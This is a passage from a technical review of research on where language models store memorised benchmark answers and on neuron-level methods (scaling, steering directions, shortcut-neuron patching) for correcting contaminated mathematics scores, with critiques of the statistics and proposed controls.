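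More recent evidence again points to the lower layers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each layer of several Pythia models contributed to learning and forgetting a passage during training, excluding code and passages with repeated subsequences. The lower layers contributed most. Intervening on a small set of influential parameters, mostly in lower attention and MLP layers, removed the memorised text from the final model. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dentan and colleagues, whose attention patterns reflect how a model produces a passage, whereas Eichin and colleagues measured where training changes the model's predictions of it. A model could store a passage in lower layers and still need higher ones to reproduce it.

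Starting a memorised passage may also involve different components from continuing it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), Lasy, Knees and Woltran searched GPT-Neo 125M for circuits, meaning small sets of connections between components. They looked for the starting circuit using prompts that stopped just before the model would either enter the memorised text or leave it. They looked for the continuing circuit by comparing prompts that had followed the memorised text with prompts that had just left it. The starting circuit had 141 connections, 0.43% of the model's total, and the continuing circuit had 14.

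Disrupting the 141 connections also reduced how often the model continued a passage with the memorised token, from 97% of cases to about 13%. The 14-connection circuit transferred poorly in the other direction and could not make the model start a passage.

These circuits came from Wikipedia text. On computer code, disrupting the 14 connections reduced the model's accuracy on memorised tokens from 77.6% to 10.2%. But when Lasy and colleagues started with prompts that had left the memorised path and restored only those connections, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 12.8%. Disrupting a component can therefore impair recall of a new kind of text even if restoring it isn't enough to recover that recall. The starting circuit also worked poorly when they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the matched prompts, so exactly what it includes may depend on how they built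 the comparison.

| Study | Model | Evidence | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Gradients | Many layers, with one prominent head in layer 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 160M | Patching between models | Distributed, with the most specific blocks in layers 1, 3 and 4 |
| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 12B | Classifiers trained on attention | Layer 6 for guessed text, last layer for recalled text |
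| Lasy and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Patching of connections | 141 connections to start, 14 to continue |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia, up to 6.9B | Contributions to loss during training | All layers, strongest in the lower ones |

None of these studies finds a special role for layers about 70% of the way through the network, which is the depth of layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-Math. In Pythia 12B, attention in the intermediate layers was most characteristic of text that the model had not memorised.

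The location also depends on the model family. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 models from six families. They disabled attention heads one at a time, by replacing each head's output with the average of the others in its layer, and measured how much of the memorised text changed. The important heads were distributed across layers similarly within a family but differently between families. The study counts OLMo 1, 2 and 3 as three families, so even successive generations from one developer can differ.

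Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3 are also successive generations. Yan and colleagues could therefore plausibly find similar layers in two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, but no patching peak in Qwen3-8B, even if all three models recall answers. This is only an analogy, because Chen, Han and Miyao tested attention heads, while Yan and colleagues found effects mainly in MLPs.

### Reciting a paragraph and retrieving a short answer

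The studies of verbatim recall are also an imperfect guide to where a model retrieves a mathematics answer. In a recitation test, the prompt is training text, and each correct token extends the match and makes the next one easier to predict. A model usually answers a competition problem after writing hundreds of tokens, which may not match anything in its training data. By then, the question that could trigger recall is far back in the text, and the solution the model has written also influences the answer.

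The length of the memorised text also matters, because a model will almost never reproduce 50 tokens of ordinary prose by chance but can easily produce a correct "4" by calculating, copying or guessing. Dentan and colleagues distinguish guessing from recall, but that distinction is harder to apply to a single number.

A short answer also leaves little to continue. If the model works through a problem in its own words and only then retrieves the answer, the closest parallel is the circuit for starting a passage. But the model might instead recite a memorised published solution from beginning to end. The circuit for continuing a passage would then be the better parallel, because the answer would be the last step of the recitation.

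The leaked questions in Yan and colleagues' experiments could include both cases. An auditor could sort the questions by comparing each solution with published ones, then patch each group separately. If one group depends on low layers and the other on middle layers, an average over all the questions would not accurately describe either group.

### Tests in which the storage place is known

In an ordinary model, nobody knows where a memorised answer is stored, so agreement between two localisation methods may only mean that they share a bias. Some researchers have therefore chosen where the answer is stored and tested whether a method can find it.

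Chang, Thomason and Jia introduced two benchmarks in 2024 for methods that locate memorised text in a model's neurons. In the injection benchmark, they fine-tuned only a chosen set of neurons on a sequence, then checked whether the methods picked out those neurons. In the deletion benchmark, they switched off the neurons that a method had located in an ordinary pretrained model and measured what the model forgot. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), three methods did well, one based on gradients and two that learn which neurons a model can do without. In the deletion benchmark, however, every method found neurons that contributed to the target sequence but struggled to erase it without also erasing other memorised sequences.

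Memorised text is harder to separate from a model's general abilities when it resembles ordinary training text. In controlled experiments, *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compared highly unusual inserted sequences with ordinary-looking ones. A gradient-based method limited the damage to the model in both cases but was less effective at removing the ordinary-looking sequences. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that, in a simplified setting, training favours solutions in which memorisation and general ability share components. Competition problems resemble many other problems in a model's training data, so they are probably closer to the ordinary-looking sequences.

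In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining the models on invented personal details, such as email addresses, for 1,200 synthetic people in six groups. They assigned each group a separate, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and training on text about a group could change only that group's weights. Training on ordinary text could change all weights. They then applied unlearning methods and checked whether these altered the weights that held the details.

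They scored this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random weight from the storage set shows more signs of editing than a random weight outside it. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely better than guessing. An "oracle" method that was given the storage set and edited only within it scored 0.915. Judged by the model's outputs, though, SimNPO made it forget almost as well as the oracle did. After further training on other synthetic people, some of the forgotten email addresses returned, and the oracle's model leaked the fewest.

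So an intervention can suppress recall while mostly changing weights that do not store the memorised content. The same could be true when resetting layers 18 to 20 lowers Qwen's accuracy on leaked questions. However, LACUNA scatters each group's details over random individual weights, which are much harder to locate than a band of three layers. It also tests methods for forgetting, not activation patching. A closer test would use the same training technique to confine a set of benchmark answers to, say, layers 10 to 12. Researchers could then apply spurious rewards and check whether patching identifies those layers or 18 to 20 again.

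Even a correct location may not be the best place to intervene. Researchers commonly confirm a location by editing it and observing the expected change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues point out that this alone does not show that the location was necessary, that it was the best one to edit, or that stronger localisation leads to better edits. When they compared locations, edits elsewhere in the network could work better. The experiment by Stoehr and colleagues is more favourable to localisation, since the high-gradient weights worked better than random ones, but it does not show that those weights were the best choice.

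### When training moves the components

A map of one model may also become outdated as training continues. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during supervised fine-tuning. They estimated each connection's causal effect on the output before and after training, and added up the changes:

circuit distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|

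In an invented example, one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, before the scaling that makes tasks comparable. The total effect hasn't changed, but the second connection now matters more than the first.

Circuits moved substantially even for tasks the models already performed well. Connections involving attention moved more than those involving MLPs. The distances were 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLPs when the researchers trained a model to forget biology knowledge, and 1.25 and 0.89 when they trained it to forget how to continue repeated patterns.

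They then tested whether locating important components before training could guide the training. They located 800 components that mattered for arithmetic, such as individual attention and MLP weight matrices, and trained only those while also trying to preserve the model's performance on a question-answering task. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random. Accuracy on both tasks was clearly higher when they instead located the components in a model that had already completed the fine-tuning. The location was therefore useful, but the earlier search had missed components that became important later.

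*Navigating by Old Maps* argues that maps of factual knowledge last longer because such knowledge depends more on MLPs, but the support for this is modest. In the biology experiment, the located components gave forgetting of 0.736 and accuracy of 0.457 on the task to be preserved, compared with 0.716 and 0.441 for random components.

The paper cites Yan and colleagues as an example of locating components first and updating them afterwards. The criticism applies only partly to their steering experiments, because they intervened on the tuned model without training it further. The criticism matters more if an auditor locates components in a base model and uses those locations after tuning, or reuses locations from one checkpoint in the next.

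MLPs are relatively stable, which is mildly encouraging for such reuse because Yan and colleagues found their strongest effects in MLPs. But a stable weight matrix can contain thousands of neurons whose roles have changed. Reinforcement learning may move circuits less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it can leave most weights unchanged.

Researchers could test whether the location stays the same during training by patching each tuned checkpoint from Yan and colleagues' perplexity test into the base model, using the same questions each time. This would show whether the drop between layers 20 and 21 appears early in training and stays there. If the drop moves, an auditor would need to locate the memorised answers again for every checkpoint.

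## Scaling neurons to raise or lower contaminated scores

In their steering experiments, Yan and colleagues choose neurons in the tuned model and intervene on that same model, so they don't rely on an outdated map of its neurons. They leave the weights unchanged and multiply the activations of a few MLP neurons by a fixed factor while the model writes its solution, to strengthen or weaken recall. If this affected only recall, an auditor could weaken recall to measure the score the model would get without it.

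### Choosing and scaling the neurons

At a given layer, Yan and colleagues select and scale neurons, each with its activation kᵢ and value vector wᵢ, as follows:

1. Run the model on a question and record every activation kᵢ.
2. Apply the logit lens to each value vector, which projects it onto the vocabulary, and keep the ten tokens that the neuron favours most.
3. Work out what fraction of the correct answer's tokens are among those ten. Call this the overlap.
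4. Score the neuron: sᵢ = |kᵢ| · (1 + λ · overlap), where λ sets how much the overlap counts.
5. Take the ten neurons with the highest scores and multiply their activations by a factor α at every step of generation.

A factor below 1 suppresses the neurons and a factor above 1 amplifies them. Ten neurons is a tiny share of a layer with more than 14,000.

The second step follows *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which found that single value vectors often promote recognisable concepts and used this to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%. Scaling neurons can therefore change what a model writes. But a neuron that promotes "4" may do so wherever a small number is likely, so the list of tokens it promotes isn't enough to link it to one memorised answer.

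In an invented example, the correct answer is "4", a single token, and λ is 2:

| Neuron | Activation kᵢ | "4" among its ten tokens? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 × (1 + 2) = 4.5 |
| B | 4.0 | No | 4.0 × (1 + 0) = 4.0 |
| C | −1.5 | Yes | 1.5 × (1 + 2) = 4.5 |

Neuron A ranks above B, although B is far more active, because A favours the correct answer. If the answer were "14", split into the tokens "1" and "4", and only "4" were on A's list, the overlap would be 0.5 and A's score would fall to 3.0.

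Activations in Qwen's MLPs can be negative, and a negative activation subtracts the value vector instead of adding it. Neuron C therefore makes "4" less likely, but it gets the same score as A because the formula uses the absolute value. Tripling C's activation would lower the probability of the correct answer further. A group of ten neurons could include some that raise this probability and some that lower it, so the net effect of scaling them is hard to predict from their scores.

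Yan and colleagues report that the selected neurons were most active, on average, at layers 19, 21 and 24, and take this as confirmation that the method finds neurons central to retrieval. However, the formula selects neurons partly for being active, and some layers may have larger activations than others. Scaling had the most effect at layer 18, which isn't one of the three peaks.

### Effects on benchmark accuracy

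Layer 18 was the most sensitive to scaling on the contaminated benchmarks, among the layers in Yan and colleagues' main results. Suppressing its selected neurons lowered accuracy by 3.8%, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4%. At layer 25, accuracy fell regardless of the scaling factor, and the researchers attribute this to disruption of the Adapter layers. Scaling had no systematic effect on their clean benchmark.

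These changes are small compared with the gain they are meant to explain. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, training with incorrect rewards added 24.1 points on MATH-500. If the 3.8% is in percentage points and is all lost recall, suppression at layer 18 removes about a sixth of such a gain.

The two effects are also close to what chance could produce. If the results cover all 772 questions in MATH-500 and MinervaMath, suppression reduced the number of correct answers by a net 29 and amplification raised it by a net 34. If any small disturbance turned 10% of answers from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, the net change would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, putting the two effects 2.4 and 2.7 standard errors from zero. That would be fairly good evidence for a layer chosen in advance, but it is weaker for a layer chosen because it was the most sensitive of several.

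Yan and colleagues' appendix has a heat map of accuracy for all 28 layers at six scaling factors from 0 to 3. The accuracies vary in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions per cell. At an accuracy of 45%, a sample of 40 has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

Layer 18 doesn't stand out on this map. Its accuracies include 37.5% and 52.5%, which are 15 points apart. Layers 20 and 22 also span 15 points (35.0% to 50.0% and 32.5% to 47.5%), and layer 12, well outside the proposed circuit, spans 17.5 (40.0% to 57.5%). If the six cells for a layer came from six independent samples of 40 questions, the highest and lowest would differ by about 20 points on average even if scaling had no effect. Cells that share the same questions should vary less, but a 15-point difference is still unremarkable.

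Layer 19, the middle Anchor layer, where the logit lens gave an early signal for "4", is harder to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Accuracy stayed between 40.0% and 45.0% at every factor, and was 40.0% both with the neurons switched off and with them tripled. Layer 25 also looks different from the main results. Accuracy was 47.5% to 52.5% under suppression and 40.0% to 42.5% under amplification, which isn't a uniform decline.

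Yan and colleagues say that the map strongly supports their circuit, citing the gain from amplifying layer 18 and the losses from switching off neurons in layers 22 and 23. Those results fit the proposed circuit, but with 168 cells in the map, some would fit it by chance. A useful test would fix the layer and scaling factor in advance, use all 772 questions, and compare the result with the effect of scaling ten equally active neurons chosen at random.

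### Two questions under amplification and suppression

Yan and colleagues also traced two MATH-500 questions through the network, including the inequality whose answer is 4. When they tripled the selected neurons' activations on that question, a formatting token became the top prediction at layer 22, one layer earlier than usual, and "4" ranked higher at layer 23. When they cut them to a fifth, the formatting token rose later and "4" became less likely. They concluded that the neurons form a "causally sufficient pathway" for recall.

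This shows that the neurons affect the probability of "4", as expected, since they were chosen partly for favouring it, but not that they retrieve a stored answer. The model can solve this inequality in three lines of algebra, and raising the probability of "4" would help whether it recalled the answer or worked it out.

The other question asks for the infinite sum of Fibonacci fractions, which is 2. Yan and colleagues report that the model fails both normally and when the neurons are suppressed, and answers correctly only when they are amplified. They interpret this as amplification activating a dormant shortcut. The amplified run is the persuasive case described earlier, in which the model made up partial sums.

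The other two runs weaken the contrast. In the suppressed run, the model gives the sum of the first 100 terms as almost exactly 3 and answers 3. In the normal run, it gives the sum of the first four terms as 2, although it is 1.675, and bases its guess about the infinite sum on that incorrect figure. So the model produced the number 2 without amplification, though it may have come from memory there too.

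The late appearance of "2" is also a problem for the interpretation. Under amplification, a different token dominates from the middle layers onward, and "2" emerges only in the last two layers. Yan and colleagues took such late emergence in LLaMA and OLMo as a sign that those models did not retrieve answers.

### Retrieving an answer or supplying it

The selection formula uses the correct answer, so amplifying the selected neurons might supply the answer instead of helping the model to retrieve it. Suppose a model gives "3" and "4" about equal probability on a question it has never seen. An experimenter who looks up the answer, finds ten active neurons that mostly promote "4" and triples their output will probably make the model answer "4", which raises accuracy using information from the answer key.

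Suppression has the reverse problem. Weakening neurons that favour "4" can lower the score of a model that correctly calculated 4, so the score after suppression is not necessarily what the model would have scored without contamination.

The clean benchmark, LiveMathBench, provides a check on this objection. If amplification worked only by supplying answers, it should also raise accuracy on LiveMathBench, provided that the neurons there were selected with the same formula. Yan and colleagues saw no such rise, so the simplest version of the objection doesn't fit their results.

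But an effect as small as the one at layer 18 could easily go undetected on LiveMathBench, where the standard error is about 4 points at 21 correct answers out of 100. A push towards the correct token also changes the answer only if that token already scored close to the top one, which is probably less common on such hard questions than on MATH-500. Answers of several tokens would further reduce the overlap in the formula.

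A more direct control would use the same MATH-500 questions with a wrong answer key. For the inequality, an experimenter would select and amplify neurons as if the answer were "3". If the model then answers "3" about as readily as it answers "4" under the original procedure, the amplification itself is producing the answers. If amplification works much better for "4", something in the model specifically supports that answer, although this could still be its ability to do the algebra. The altered version of the question, whose correct answer is 9, would help to separate algebra from memory. On that version, amplifying the neurons selected for "4" should bring back the old answer more often in a contaminated model than in a clean one.

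An even simpler test would be to set λ to zero, so that the formula selects the most active neurons without using the answer. If suppressing them still lowered contaminated scores and left clean ones unchanged, the answer key could not be the cause.

### An audit that intervenes only on flagged questions

Scaling neurons on every question may damage answers the model worked out, so Yan and colleagues propose a gated audit, which uses a leakage probe at layer 19 to decide when to intervene. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the probe's scores on negative controls, which are questions that should not be contaminated. They halve the activations of 50 neurons (α = 0.5) only when a question scores above this threshold.

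| Questions | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-to-right | 128 | 79 |
| Fresh set 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Fresh set 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Fresh set 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Fresh set 4 | 100 | 3 |

On the wrong-to-right questions, accuracy fell from 100%, the starting value by definition, to 85.16%, or from 128 correct answers to 109.

The probe falsely flagged 3 of the 330 fresh questions, about the 1% expected from a cut-off at the 99th percentile if those questions resemble the controls. That is a good result for the probe, but it isn't evidence that the neurons are specific to memorised answers. On three of the four sets, the audit never intervened, so it could not have changed any score. To test the neurons, an experimenter would have to halve them on fresh questions, flagged or not, and count how many correct answers the model loses.

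The audit touched only the 79 flagged questions, so its 19 losses must all be among them, and 60 of the 79 answers survived. There are several possible reasons:

- The model recalled these answers through other neurons, or half the usual activation was enough.
- The model could work out these answers, whether or not it had seen the questions.
- The probe flagged some of the questions for a reason other than memorisation.

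The audit results don't distinguish between these cases, which lead to very different corrected scores. If the model worked out all 60 surviving answers, it recalled the other 19 flagged answers, or 15% of the wrong-to-right group, and removing them would lower a MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. If it recalled all 79 flagged answers, the share rises to 62% and the score would fall by 15.8 points. Neither estimate includes the 49 questions that the probe did not flag, some of which may also be memorised.

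In the layer tests, the base model answered 78% of the wrong-to-right MATH-500 questions correctly when the researchers ran it again. If that rate applies to the flagged questions, the base model would fail about 17 of the 79, close to the 19 that the audit removed. The audit may therefore have cancelled most of what spurious training added on these questions. If so, the base model could already answer most of the remaining 60, by recall or calculation, and the audit would leave any earlier contamination in place.

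This comparison assumes that the 19 lost questions are the contaminated ones. Halving the activations of 50 active neurons could disrupt a model enough that it fails questions it hadn't memorised, and a few answers might change on a second run anyway. The tuned model scored 98% rather than 100% on these questions in the layer tests. An auditor should repeat the intervention on the same 79 questions with 50 equally active neurons chosen at random, then check whether the base model fails the 19 questions that the audit removed.

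Questions that the model still answers correctly at α = 0.5 need a separate test. If the tuned model also solves most of the 60 questions with altered numbers, it probably worked out the original answers. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0 in steps would help test the rest. If the model then fails the original questions but still solves the altered ones, the neurons were still supporting recall at half strength.

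### One direction between recall and reasoning

An intervention that doesn't use the answer key would avoid much of this difficulty. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, steer models with one vector for all questions. They ran four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that call for reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and on questions that call for recall, such as the name of a capital city. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

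r = mean(x | reasoning questions) − mean(x | recall questions)

Adding α · r to the residual stream moves the model towards its usual state on reasoning questions, and a negative α moves it towards recall. An experimenter can also remove the component along r completely:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In an invented two-number example, the averages are (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for recall, so r is (2, 0). Adding half of r to a state of (0, 2) gives (1, 2), and removing the component from (4, 2) gives (0, 2).

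Adding the vector raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. Gains on the reasoning questions in the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.9 to 15.5 points. Subtracting the vector improved accuracy on recall questions. Hong and colleagues chose α for each dataset on separate validation questions, which guards against tuning to the test set. A comparison with a random vector of the same length, with α tuned the same way, would show how much of the gain depends on this particular direction.

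Hong and colleagues compared accuracy on GSM8K with accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, which contains 100 GSM8K problems, each in 50 versions with different numbers. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push (α = −0.05) raised accuracy on GSM8K a little. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and were partly answering it from memory.

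This resembles the comparison with altered questions that Yan and colleagues' experiments lack, and it needs no answer key at the time of the intervention. The result is only suggestive, because the altered problems may be harder, so any disturbance could reduce accuracy on them more. A stronger test would apply the same intervention to a model known not to have trained on GSM8K.

It is also unclear whether r measures the kind of memory that matters for contamination. Hong and colleagues' recall questions ask for facts, whereas a memorised competition problem looks like a reasoning question even if the model recalls its answer. They sorted the MMLU-Pro questions by having GPT-4o score each one from 0 to 1, with instructions to add 0.5 if the question contained numerical values or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation step. The direction may therefore partly distinguish questions with numbers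 from questions without them. That would explain why it works across subjects and languages, but it would not help an auditor tell one mathematics question from another.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much the separation between 200 mathematics questions and 200 factual ones in Qwen3-0.6B depends on wording. A single direction separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 0.991, even though Nabi had matched the groups for length. Such a clean separation is therefore weak evidence about memory, because the vocabulary of a question is almost enough to identify its group.

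Nabi mainly asked whether the direction survives reinforcement learning. The study computed the direction separately in the base model and in a public checkpoint that other developers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Averaged over the layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was lowest around layer 15, at 0.173. The new direction still separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00, so the distinction remained readable after training, although its position in the residual stream had changed.

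This matters for methods that compute a direction once and keep using it. In *Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) compute a direction before GRPO and hold it fixed throughout training. They give extra reward to novel solutions on the reasoning side and less to solutions on the other side. They argue that GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the geometry largely intact. With Qwen3-4B-Base, their method scored 83.0% on MATH-500 and 18.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 77.4% and 10.4% for ordinary GRPO.

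Nabi does not claim that this method fails, and the two sets of results are compatible. A fixed direction can be a useful training signal even if it no longer matches how the model currently distinguishes between tasks. But the higher scores don't show that the method reduced recall.

An auditor who wants to measure recall has a stricter requirement, because the direction must still mean the same thing in the tuned model. The cosine of 0.453 between the old and new directions isn't enough to establish that. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the old and new directions are much more similar than chance, and the old one might still separate the groups well after training. Nabi scored each direction only in its own model and did not steer with either one. The study also covers only one small model and one checkpoint, so it can't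 show how quickly the direction moves or which part of the training moved it.

The practical test is to apply the old direction to the tuned model and measure how well it separates the groups and the effect of adding it to the residual stream. The layer-19 probe in Yan and colleagues' audit needs the same test because it is also a direction in the residual stream. If further training rotates the relevant states, a threshold set on one checkpoint could miss memorised answers in the next or flag clean questions.

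## Correcting a score by restoring base-model activations

When Yan and colleagues scale neurons, they have to choose a scaling factor, and the corrected score depends on their choice. It is less arbitrary to use the base model's activations, which are what the neurons would have had without fine-tuning. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for "shortcut neurons", which they think let a contaminated model answer without working through the problem. They then replace those neurons' activations with the base model's while the fine-tuned model writes its solution.

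### Locating and patching the neurons

The method needs two fine-tuned copies of one base model. Zhu and colleagues train one copy on general instructions mixed with benchmark test questions, and the other on a mixture without them. In the main experiments, the first copy's training set of 25,000 examples includes 657 leaked questions, half of the GSM8K test set.

They first score each neuron by how differently it responds in the two copies:

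Sᵢ = √( mean of (aᵢ,contaminated − aᵢ,clean)² over the benchmark questions )

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i at the last token of the question. If aᵢ differs between the two copies by 3 on one question and by 1 on another, Sᵢ is √5, or about 2.2.

A neuron can differ for reasons unrelated to memorised answers, so they add a causal test. They patch base-model activations into both copies, one group of 512 adjacent neurons at a time, and measure accuracy (A):

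C = (A_contaminated − A_contaminated, patched) + 1 − (A_clean − A_clean, patched)

C is high if the patch lowers the contaminated copy's score without lowering the clean copy's. Patching the full set of neurons they finally chose lowered one contaminated LLaMA2-7B model's score from 80.0% to 30.2% and raised a clean one's from 20.2% to 21.5%, so C = 0.498 + 1 + 0.013 = 1.511. A patch that lowered both scores by 15 points would give C = 1, the same as a patch that did nothing.

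Correcting a score requires patching the chosen neurons again at every generated token. Each time, both models run on the question and the solution so far, and the tuned model generates the next token with the base model's activations in those neurons.

Zhu and colleagues chose how many neurons to patch by gradually increasing the number. At about 5,000 neurons (1.4% of the total in LLaMA2-7B), the contaminated model's accuracy had fallen to roughly the clean model's, which had barely changed. At 20,000, both models got worse. They also patched randomly chosen neurons, a control that Yan and colleagues' scaling experiments lacked. A stricter control would use random neurons whose activations differ as much between the two copies as those of the selected neurons, because many neurons probably change little in fine-tuning and restoring them would have little effect whatever their role.

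### Corrected scores on GSM8K

The table gives accuracy on the 657 leaked questions before and after patching.

| Added in fine-tuning | LLaMA2-7B before | LLaMA2-7B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| The leaked questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| The leaked questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% |
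| Paraphrases of them, once | 33.4% | 20.5% | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| GSM8K training set | 35.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |

With five exposures, patching removes 81% of LLaMA2's gain over the base model and 89% of Mistral's, far larger effects than the 3.8% that Yan and colleagues obtained by suppressing neurons at one layer. The result for paraphrases also matters, because a method that disrupted only word-for-word recall might have missed them.

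Patching the same neurons also brings contaminated scores closer to the base model's on other mathematics benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA2 five times on MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, then patched the neurons they had already located using GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 38.5%, compared with 29.1% for the base model. On MATH it fell from 29.6% to 12.8%, compared with 8.5% for the base model. These results are more convincing than the GSM8K ones because the researchers had not used these benchmarks to choose the neurons. The location does not transfer between architectures, however, so they had to search again for LLaMA-3-8B. They also ran a new search for ARC-Challenge, a science exam benchmark, where patching lowered the accuracy of a model contaminated through continued pretraining from 76.8% to 59.3% and raised that of a clean model from 52.8% to 55.7%.

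To check for side effects, Zhu and colleagues patched LLaMA2 models that had not been trained on MAWPS or MMLU and tested them on both. MMLU scores changed by at most 1.7 points. MAWPS scores changed by −3.7 to +5.4 points, which they do not consider significant. But a method that can shift an uncontaminated score by 5 points is too imprecise to compare models with similar scores.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

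A corrected score should also rank models by their real ability. Zhu and colleagues compared the simulated models' patched scores with the same models' scores on problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, a mathematics dataset that they treat as uncontaminated. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.970.

Much of that agreement comes from pooling two model families. Every Mistral model scores higher than every LLaMA2 model on both measures, so a method that ranked models at random within each family would still average a correlation of about 0.75. When calculated from the published scores for each family separately, the correlation after patching is about 0.80 for LLaMA2 and 0.93 for Mistral. Without patching, it is 0.88 for LLaMA2 and 0.75 for Mistral, so patching improved the ranking for Mistral but not for LLaMA2.

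Across 19 public models, patched GSM8K scores had a correlation above 0.95 with scores on the mathematics part of MixEval, a benchmark designed to match real user queries. The unpatched scores already had a correlation of about 0.92. Most of the improvement comes from one model, llamaRAGdrama, whose GSM8K score fell from 45.2% to 21.7% after patching, closer to its MixEval score of 15.5. Patching was useful for catching this outlier, but it changed the order of the other models much less.

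Patching also leaves heavily contaminated models level with uncontaminated ones. After patching, LLaMA2 scores 30.2% with five exposures to the test questions and 28.5% with training on the legitimate training set. For Mistral the figures are 45.6% and 45.3%. With 657 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so both differences are within sampling error. On the reference problems, the uncontaminated Mistral model is clearly better, at 42.8% compared with 39.5%. Patching removed nearly all of the contaminated model's 39-point advantage on GSM8K, but it did not put the uncontaminated model ahead.

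### Format shortcut or lost skill

Patching also lowered the scores of uncontaminated models. LLaMA2 trained on GSM8K's own training set, which contains no test questions, fell from 35.0% to 28.5% when patched. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lost points to a format shortcut. They argue that such a model has an unfair advantage because it was trained on the benchmark's style of question, which real users don't follow. A critic could reply that the model learned arithmetic from several thousand worked problems and that patching removed some of that ability.

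The next table shows the lead, in points, of the model trained on the GSM8K training set over the model trained only on general instructions. If the lead on GSM8K comes mostly from format, it should be much smaller on the reference problems, though this is only a rough test.

| Model | Lead on reference problems | Lead on GSM8K before patching | Lead on GSM8K after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.6 | 14.8 | 7.0 |
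| Mistral-7B | 6.3 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −0.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |

The two LLaMA models fit the format explanation, since most or all of their lead disappears on other problems. Mistral fits the critic's explanation, since its lead is almost as large on the reference problems as on GSM8K, yet patching removed two thirds of its GSM8K lead. The comparison is approximate because a point on one benchmark may not be equivalent to a point on the other.

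One side-effect result supports Zhu and colleagues. After patching, the MAWPS score of the LLaMA2 model trained on the GSM8K training set rose from 39.9% to 45.2%. It should have fallen if the patch had removed arithmetic skill. A direct test would rewrite the GSM8K questions as a user might ask them, keeping the numbers. If patching removes only a format advantage, it should barely lower the uncontaminated model's score on the rewritten questions.

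Even if Zhu and colleagues are right about format, an auditor has to decide whether to subtract the gain from practising a benchmark's format. This field doesn't usually count such practice as data contamination, and if the correction also removes the gain from leaked answers, the auditor can't tell how much of the drop in score came from those answers.

### The base model as the target

Restoring base activations makes a tuned model more like its base, so the method could simply be undoing the good effects of fine-tuning along with the bad. But a public model can keep a large improvement over its base with 5,000 neurons patched. The Mistral model flux-7b-v0.2 scored 71.6% before patching and 73.3% after, compared with 40.0% for the Mistral base.

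Results from other researchers are less favourable. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tested shortcut neuron patching on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which measures resistance to common misconceptions. They trained each contaminated model on leaked questions three times, and tuned a clean counterpart on the same number of examples, none of them from the benchmark. The clean counterpart's score provides a target other than the base model's score.

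| Model and benchmark | Contaminated | Patched | Clean counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 90.5% | 41.6% | 67.0% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 89.2% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| LLaMA-3, MMLU | 92.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 97.6% | 68.4% | 55.5% |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 97.6% | 66.8% | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-3, TruthfulQA | 98.6% | 81.8% | 47.4% |

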